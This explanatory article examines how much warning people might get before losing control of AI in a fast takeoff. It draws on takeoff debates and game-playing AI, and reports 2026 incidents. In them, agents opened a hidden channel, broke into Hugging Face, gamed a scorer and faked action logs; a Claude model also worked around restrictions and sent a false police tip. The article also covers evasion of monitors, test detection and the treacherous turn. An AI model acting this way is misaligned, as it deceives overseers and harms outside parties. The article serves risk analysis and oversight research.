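# Time between the first warning signs and loss of human control in a fast AI takeoff

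## The question and its terms

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers on AI risk think this transition could be so short that governments, companies and researchers would see the first clear sign of danger but lose the power to stop the systems before they had worked out what it meant and agreed on a response. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a strong version of this worry, in which AI systems could take control of the world "before any human can react". The paper notes that people need a very different approach if capability instead grows over many decades and never gets far past the human level.

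This claim is about time, and someone can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a six-premise argument for catastrophe and does not regard a sudden takeoff as essential to it. Speed matters because it affects how much people can still correct once they learn that something is wrong. According to the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the advantage of a slow takeoff is that if current safety methods fail, people can change them before AI becomes much more powerful.

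### The warning interval and the response time

The *first warning* is the earliest observable sign that AI systems threaten human control. It might be a test result, an incident or a jump in what the systems can do, and it dates from the day someone could have seen it, even if no one noticed it. *Loss of control* is the point after which people can no longer stop or correct those systems. The *warning interval* is the calendar time between the two. *Response time* is the calendar time people take to notice a warning, interpret it, decide what to do and do it.

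Carlsmith's argument ends with AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. People could lose control, meaning the ability to prevent this outcome, well before they felt its effects. One of his premises is that deployed systems will seek power in unintended and damaging ways, with a rough threshold of $1 trillion in total damage. The next is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity. Damage of $1 trillion would be hard to miss and might serve as a warning, so any time between these two stages belongs to the warning interval. An earlier sign would make the interval longer.

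A response can work only if it fits:

*noticing + interpreting + deciding + acting < time from first warning to loss of control*

A response must meet this condition to come in time, but it may still fail, because a decision made quickly can be wrong.

Noticing a warning sign depends on who is looking and how often. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. A sign that appears a week after one yearly review would not be assessed until the next, fifty-one weeks later. Interpreting the sign means settling whether it points to a real danger, a fluke or a faulty test. This could also take a while. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation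 and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. Deciding requires someone with the authority to choose, and acting includes everything from switching off a system to enforcing a new law.

Shortening one of these steps saves little time overall if another step takes up most of it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. Designing the vaccine in an hour would therefore barely shorten the total delay.

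People can do part of the work before any warning comes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners fix triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners then don't have to argue about when to reconsider their plans, though they still have to reconsider them. A fast partial response can also lengthen the interval. For example, a temporary halt to training, if it holds, gives slower institutions time to finish their response. If no observable sign precedes loss of control, the interval is zero, neither measure helps, and everything depends on what else people did beforehand.

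### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three speeds

The reasoning behind a fast takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers repeat this passage, including Vinge in *Vernor Vinge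 on the Singularity*.

Good's passage describes the loop and the control problem but gives no time span. His reasoning would hold whether each machine took twenty years or an afternoon to design its successor. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over how long the change would take. According to the writer Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change over decades or longer, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

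The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) names three possible speeds for a takeoff, based on how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Institutions have time to adapt to a slow takeoff. Bostrom writes of a fast one: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In such a case, people would lose control before they noticed the first warning signs.

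Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, he treats the growth of machine intelligence as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise steeply once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, while recalcitrance stays level or falls. The guide objects that many technologies attract more money and interest without any single project coming to rival the rest of the world, and that the chapter offers too few quantities to show why AI would be different. Later growth models are attempts to supply those quantities.

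### Other ways to measure a takeoff

Bostrom's labels never became standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also measure takeoff from near human level, but they say a fast takeoff can take months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades. An eight-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom and "fast" for them, so the labels are of little use without a time span.

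Paul Christiano, the other party to the 2021 debate, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy rather than by the machine itself. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which means growth of roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years means about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because whenever someone can build something impressive, someone could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been worth a lot. In a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived.

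Yudkowsky objects that very little of this may show up in economic output. For example, regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work. In his main scenario, the world economy grows about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, so it never doubles within four years.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, chose a measure that avoids this difficulty. It is the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that a job counts once an AI is capable of doing it, even if no company yet uses one for it. Davidson's central forecast was about three years for this period, and then another one to twelve months from AI that matches human professionals to AI that far surpasses them. Bostrom's measure starts roughly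 where Davidson's ends, so the same forecast is a takeoff of about three years in Davidson's terms and of one to twelve months in Bostrom's.

A made-up economy shows how far the verdicts can differ. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI technology could advance gradually without having a major effect on GDP until it was about to transform everything. In the discussion of the post, Christiano offered a simple model in which AI can replace people in any task, world output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table sets human output at a constant 100 and adds a second economy in which AI output quadruples every year.

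| Year | AI output (tripling) | World output (tripling) | AI output (quadrupling) | World output (quadrupling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 3.1 | 103.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

In both economies, world output doubles between year 4 and year 5. Where AI output triples each year, world output had already almost doubled over the previous four years. A little ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff is slow on Christiano's definition. Where AI output quadruples each year, world output had risen by only half, so the takeoff is fast. AI output in this second economy still grew by the same factor every year, and an engineer tracking the technology would call it gradual. But an economist would have seen world output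 grow by about 3% in total by year 2, then nearly triple over the next three years.

Christiano expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would slow the takeoff. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability is in cases near the boundary of his definition, where calling the takeoff fast or slow makes little difference to how much time people would have.

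### Why continuous does not mean slow

"Continuous" means that a curve has no gaps or jumps, but doesn't specify how long the growth takes. Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but which is too steep to ski down safely. CeSIA's textbook associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, but an exponential curve can have any doubling time. Capability that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If it doubles every week, the same growth takes ten weeks, and the curve is still continuous.

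In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson gave a reason to expect a steep curve. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a great many copies. If a future model did AI research as well as the average researcher at OpenAI, he estimated, the company could go from hundreds of expert researchers to tens of millions. He expected AI progress to follow its existing trend but much faster, with less than a year between expert-level AI researchers and systems that could easily overthrow humanity. He pointed out that laboratories could choose not to use AI this way. Bottlenecks could also lengthen the interval, because millions of artificial researchers may still have to wait months for a training run to finish.

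Smooth progress on one scale can also produce abrupt change on another. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports that the system seems to be improving on some benchmark. A later tripling, from 66 to 200, transforms society within a year.

Christiano hopes for advance notice because, he argues, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this order but disputes how long the gap will be. He says that before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but only one hour earlier. He accuses Christiano of tacitly taking "before" to mean five years when five days would fit the argument equally well. Five days' notice would not help an institution that needs months to respond.

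Alexander sides mostly with Christiano. When he wrote, in 2022, programs that write code were already making AI research a little easier, and superintelligence was clearly not a few days away. Anyone who predicts a long period in which better AI brings no further help with research, followed by a sudden jump, needs specific evidence for that pattern. This is a good reason to doubt the gap of five days but a weaker reason to expect five years, since useful precursors could also come only a few months before superintelligence, which may be less time than governments need.

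## What counts as a first warning, and why it may come late

The length of the warning interval depends on what people accept as a warning, and writers on AI risk have at least four kinds of sign in mind.

One kind of first warning is a *measured capability*, a test result showing that AI systems can do something that would help them escape control, whether or not any system has tried. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains several. Overseers often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, so the more a model can do without writing anything, the harder it is to monitor. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached only six-minute problems, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),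 a Chinese news report on the findings.

People may also take misbehaviour in tests as a warning, though it often looks harmless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an example from a decade ago, a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

An *incident outside the laboratory* affects people or computers that are not part of the experiment. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

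The last type of warning is *public alarm from experts*. Bostrom's 2014 book is an early example. More recently, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond what society can keep up with. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it.

Suppose, for illustration, that people lost control of AI on 1 July 2027. The warning interval would be about thirteen years counting from Bostrom's book, about eleven from the boat-racing program, one year from the Hugging Face break-in, and seven months from AISI's measurement. If people accepted only an open takeover attempt by AI systems as a warning, they might have had a few hours. Someone who expects years of warning and someone who expects none could therefore agree about every event and disagree only about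 which one counts as the first warning.

Counting from the earliest signs gives the longest intervals, but those signs are also the least persuasive. No government would halt an industry over a fault in a simulation, such as a boat going in circles. A response starts only when someone with the power to act believes the warning, and several things can delay that.

### Nobody has agreed on the alarm

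Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, explains the delay with a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that the students in company saw the smoke but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, yet people get up when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks silly for leaving.

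He argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, has no such alarm. No agreed event will make it socially safe to say that it is time to act, so each expert can keep watching the others. Experts also misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran a reactor in which it did.

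The writer Gwern Branwen said in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved erratically with users, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted by a reader in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug that someone will soon patch.

The Hugging Face break-in is a partial counterexample, because both OpenAI and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called it a "warning shot". But people still disagreed about what the warning meant. OpenAI plans to tighten security and do more work on the models' behaviour, while Axios reported researchers' view that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. Some readers doubted that the agents had "gone rogue" and thought they were just trying very hard to finish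 a task. Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing triggers in advance, which would settle some of these arguments before an incident if people chose the right triggers.

### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

Bostrom describes a case in which an AI shows no alarming behaviour until it is too late. The AI has goals its developers would reject, and it understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. While it is weak, cooperating serves those goals best. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has that reason to cooperate and acts on those goals. Bostrom calls this change the *treacherous turn*.

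An unsafe AI that waits before turning against its operators gives the same test results as a safe one until it turns. The safety record may even become more reassuring over time. Bostrom imagines a world in which early driverless cars crash, later and smarter ones crash less, and people learn from many such cases that smarter AI is safer. That lesson holds only while AI systems are too weak to benefit from pretending to be safe.

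The usual objection is that this AI would need to understand its situation, plan over a long period and never make a revealing mistake, all at the same time. If these abilities develop unevenly, some systems will attempt deception before they are good at it, and people will catch them.

The Hugging Face agents give this objection some support. Cotra (2026), one of the independent researchers who investigated the incident, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. She writes that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained a faked entry, in which the agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. The fakes were meant to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, but the same methods would have altered logs that people read. Most were small trials and fairly easy to spot, so these systems did pass through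 a clumsy stage. However, the investigators discovered the falsification only on their second-to-last day of work, and nobody knows how long the clumsy stage will last in later models.

### The strongest systems work inside companies first

A sign can also be visible to only a few people. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before they release them, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of AI research without anyone outside noticing. Most of the Hugging Face activity came from a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release. Outsiders could not have tested it, and they learned of its behaviour because it reached another company's servers.

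One advantage of internal use is that it can give earlier warning, because developers can see a problem months before the public uses the same kind of model. But developers have to look for problems and report the ones they find. Reporting rules and outside evaluators working within the companies could help with both.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests are the easiest way to get an early warning, but they work best when the model behaves as it would elsewhere. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

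A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so the rate of suspicion alone doesn't show that the results were wrong. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states looks for signs both that the model treats a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

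A pass on a safety test looks the same from outside whether or not dangerous models can recognise the test, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if they can. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, a test exposes 90% of dangerous models, and safe models always pass. About 1% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it exposes only 10% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is almost the same share as before testing.

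AISI also tested whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour as it happened. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach). The monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards and told it to escape, so the result measures ability and is weak evidence of how often the model would do this unprompted.

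### Carlsmith's case for early correction

Some warnings may still come early enough to be useful. Carlsmith's reason for expecting this is that weaker AI systems will fail first, in settings where they can do limited harm. A company loses customers if its product lies to them, so it has a motive to find out why. Researchers also get a real failure to study, and regulators get stronger evidence than a thought experiment. After enough of these failures, people may have corrected the problem before anyone builds a system that could use it to take control.

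In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that his earlier premises held and that the systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. His estimate implies that even after harm on that scale, people are more likely than not to prevent that outcome.

His argument is conditional. If "very little calendar time" separates the first significant warning shots from highly capable agents that can plan strategically, the evidence has less time to influence research and decisions. The research group AI Impacts quotes this condition in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* and compares the problem to stopping a car. Stopping distance includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press the pedal.

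AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that AI may help people detect and respond to risks faster, as well as speeding up the risks themselves. This is plausible for searching through records, which AI systems already do. It is less clear that AI would help a parliament or a board of directors agree sooner on what to give up.

The correction also has to address the cause of the failure. After its own incidents, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. This training could give a model better aims, or it could merely teach the model to behave well when it expects someone to check. Reported incidents would fall either way, and people who took the drop as proof of success would lose some of the time they had gained from the early failures.

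### Would people act on a clear warning?

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubts that even a clear warning sign would lead governments to act well. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when in early 2021 he advised people concerned about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice, particularly on banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Conditions looked favourable, because millions of people had just died and few researchers wanted to do this work, much of which was publicly funded. Yet by his account the effort achieved "approximately nothing". He sees even less reason to expect governments to act well on AI, because it has an enormous industry behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

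In the discussion of his post, one reader answered that COVID is a single example and that governments can be good at one thing and bad at another, even when the first is harder. This left the reader with perhaps a 10% hope of sensible government action on AI. Others suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, as better precedents. One of them recalled from earlier research that things are easy to ban when nobody badly wants them, which weakens both examples. Limits on nuclear weapons seem a stronger precedent because many states would have liked to have them, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit their spread and had the power to pressure smaller countries. With advanced AI, the strongest countries want the technology for themselves and companies profit from it.

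Another reply was that governments might not need to do anything new. They already fund computing, impose sanctions and break up large companies, and after a warning they might only need to redirect these powers. Soares had heard a version of this view and said he did not really understand it. He had more sympathy for the idea that people who take AI risk seriously will hold more senior positions by the time a warning comes, although he doubted that sensible advisers have much effect.

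Several readers replied that Soares was focused on the wrong audience, because a warning shot could persuade researchers and companies without moving a government. The events of 2026 support this reply more than the others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model responsible (the numbers that make up the trained system) and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed.

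The response from government is harder to judge. On 30 September 2026, 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing shows that an incident can get a legislature's attention, but Soares could reply that pandemics also produced plenty of hearings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, raises the concern that humanity might do very little in response to a clear warning, or do something that backfires.

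### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in started as a smaller problem two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note for other agents in an internal system that developers had not intended agents to use for messages. More agents found the channel and wrote to one another, and some reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next problem did not know that the channel existed or why it mattered.

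The next problem was an outage on 4 July, caused by the agents' heavy use of the system. The security team opened an incident the following day, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system. The rebuild happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents stuck on very difficult tasks had set up a new channel, and on 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

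Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents on the channel, 700 of which took part in the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They had already found a way to cheat on their test, and most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the cheating would pass.

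Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. On 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI later admitted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

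Anthropic's incidents were smaller but took longer to find. Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the review had missed. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

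In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, some of them on government websites. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task because of a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam. It had gone no further.

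| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Disclosed | Delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised channel | From 12 May | Late May, but without seeing its importance | 5 August | About two weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Eight days |
| Three Claude incidents in cybersecurity tests | Earliest in April | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
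| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | 9 September | About seven months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October to police, 9 October to the public | At most 81 days |

In most of these cases, noticing took longer than anything that came after it. After OpenAI's alert went off, the company took one day to find the culprit and another to tell the public. The first row is an exception because somebody noticed within about two weeks, but the company as a whole did not understand what the channel meant until after the July alert.

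The delays might shrink now that companies know what to look for. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts with a broad filter, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. They found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. No human team could have read that much, so AI did speed up the search for warnings in this case, as AI Impacts' counterargument suggests. But Anthropic was searching old records, months after some of the events, and relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other copies of Claude.

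### Did these warnings come early?

An optimist can point out that these incidents taught people a great deal and did little harm. As far as anyone knows, the agents never came close to taking control of anything that mattered to the wider world, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The agents also discussed their plans in plain words, which let investigators reconstruct what had happened. Carlsmith hoped for early failures of this kind, and they count against a strong form of the treacherous turn in which the first visible misbehaviour is also the last.

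According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an effective warning must be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. The Hugging Face incident was sudden and, at least to Cotra, unexpected. It was less visceral, since nobody was hurt, and the false tip made so little impression that it sat in a spam folder for eleven weeks. We can't tell whether either warning was timely, because nobody knows when people would otherwise lose control. These systems were too weak to take over, but that doesn't show how long it will be until others are strong enough.

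Cotra thinks the time could be short. She writes that, compared with the simple cheating researchers were documenting six months earlier, this incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. One reader objected that most ways of taking over would not be possible in six months. Another took her to mean, based on a clarification she had published, that only the first step would be possible by then. Her "halfway" is a judgement of how serious the incident was and isn't based on a measured scale.

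Her point about visibility is stronger, because it does not depend on that date. The agents in July were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried, and that the next such group might leave no clear trace. AISI's finding that newer models evade a monitor more often supports her view. If she is right, people could see fewer incidents as the danger grows, and the months after July 2026 could look like progress even if the problem remained.

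The warning also came late within the incident itself. The agents rebuilt their channel on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers three days later, but OpenAI's alert didn't come until 19 July. In the meantime the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on the day of the alert they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. So even if the warning came years before any loss of control, OpenAI noticed it only after the agents had done most of what they set out to do. More capable agents might have left the company with much less to protect after the same eleven days.

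## How fast game-playing programs passed human players

The best-known example of machines quickly overtaking people comes from board games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started learning chess by playing random moves. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already far better than any person. The four hours cover only part of one program's training, though, and people had been writing chess programs for about sixty years. Some writers, including Yudkowsky in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, draw conclusions about general AI from results like this.

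AlphaZero followed a series of programs for Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, learned Go without using records of human games. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

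### How the programs teach themselves

DeepMind first trained the earlier versions of AlphaGo on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage and learned by *self-play*, which means playing against copies of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which a neural network guides a search, the search produces games, and the games improve the network.

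The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The adjustable numbers are random at first, so the output is worthless.

AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, because always choosing the move its network rates highest would repeat the network's mistakes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it ran 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position,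 the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the average for every move that led there.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 30%. The search tries A first, but A keeps leading to positions with low values, so later simulations go mostly to B. If B ends up with 600 of the 800 visits and A with 100, their new probabilities are 75% and 12.5%. The program then uses these probabilities to pick its move.

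It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the result supplies the second lesson. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

*loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²*

In the first term, *z* is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and *v* is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, the term is 1.96. A prediction of −0.9 would have made it 0.01. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, *p*, with those from the search, *π*, and is smallest when the two match. In the example, it pushes the network towards giving B 75% straight away. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, from growing too large, and the constant *c* sets how much this matters.

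After the adjustment, the network's first guesses are closer to what the search found. The next search starts from these guesses and can find even better moves, which become the new target. The opponent is the same program, so it improves at the same rate and the games never become too easy to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero repeated this loop in rounds of 25,000 games. An updated network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of the games between them, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning (Plaat, 2026). Discover reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which is about 196 rounds, or one every 22 minutes. AlphaZero dropped the trial match and updated a single network continuously.

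People still gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game, which it needs to simulate moves, and designed the network's input and output to fit each board. The same settings worked for all three games with few changes, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and a network that has learned shogi can't play Go well.

### What an Elo rating measures

DeepMind tracked the programs' progress with Elo ratings, which express a player's strength relative to other players. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

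*expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))*

For example, DeepMind rated its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The gap is 327 points, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.82)), or about 0.87, which means AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 games in 100. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of the 100 games the two programs played.

Only the difference between two Elo ratings matters. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, whether the two are beginners or champions. The scale has no natural zero, and a rating in Go can't be compared with one in chess. Rating differences can still show how much each part of a program contributes. Plaat estimates that search adds around 2,000 points for AlphaGo Zero. By the Elo formula, the trained network without search would win about one game in 100,000 against the same network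 with search.

### Hours and days of training

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had taken several months to train. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to 0. In a second run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days and was still improving slowly when the run ended after 40 days.

DeepMind published two different sets of results for AlphaZero. The first appeared in a 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues. *Science* published the full evaluation in December 2018, after what VentureBeat (2018) described as months of revisions. The later figures in the table come from *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's summary of the *Science* article (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

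| Program and version of the results | Game | Earlier program | Training time to pass it | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | Go | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | Go | AlphaGo Master | 21 days | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 12 hours |
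| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2018 article | Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2018 article | Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2018 article | Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days |

The chess and shogi figures hardly changed between the AlphaZero preprint and the published paper, but the time to pass AlphaGo Lee at Go rose from 8 hours to 30. The average training step took about nine times as long in the later Go run, although both runs lasted 700,000 steps. The claim that AlphaZero mastered Go in eight hours relies on the preprint's figure.

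These times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. In the preprint, AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and 64 newer TPUs trained the network. The finished program needed only four TPUs to play a match. With one TPU, generating the games from the first four hours of chess training would have taken about two years and three months.

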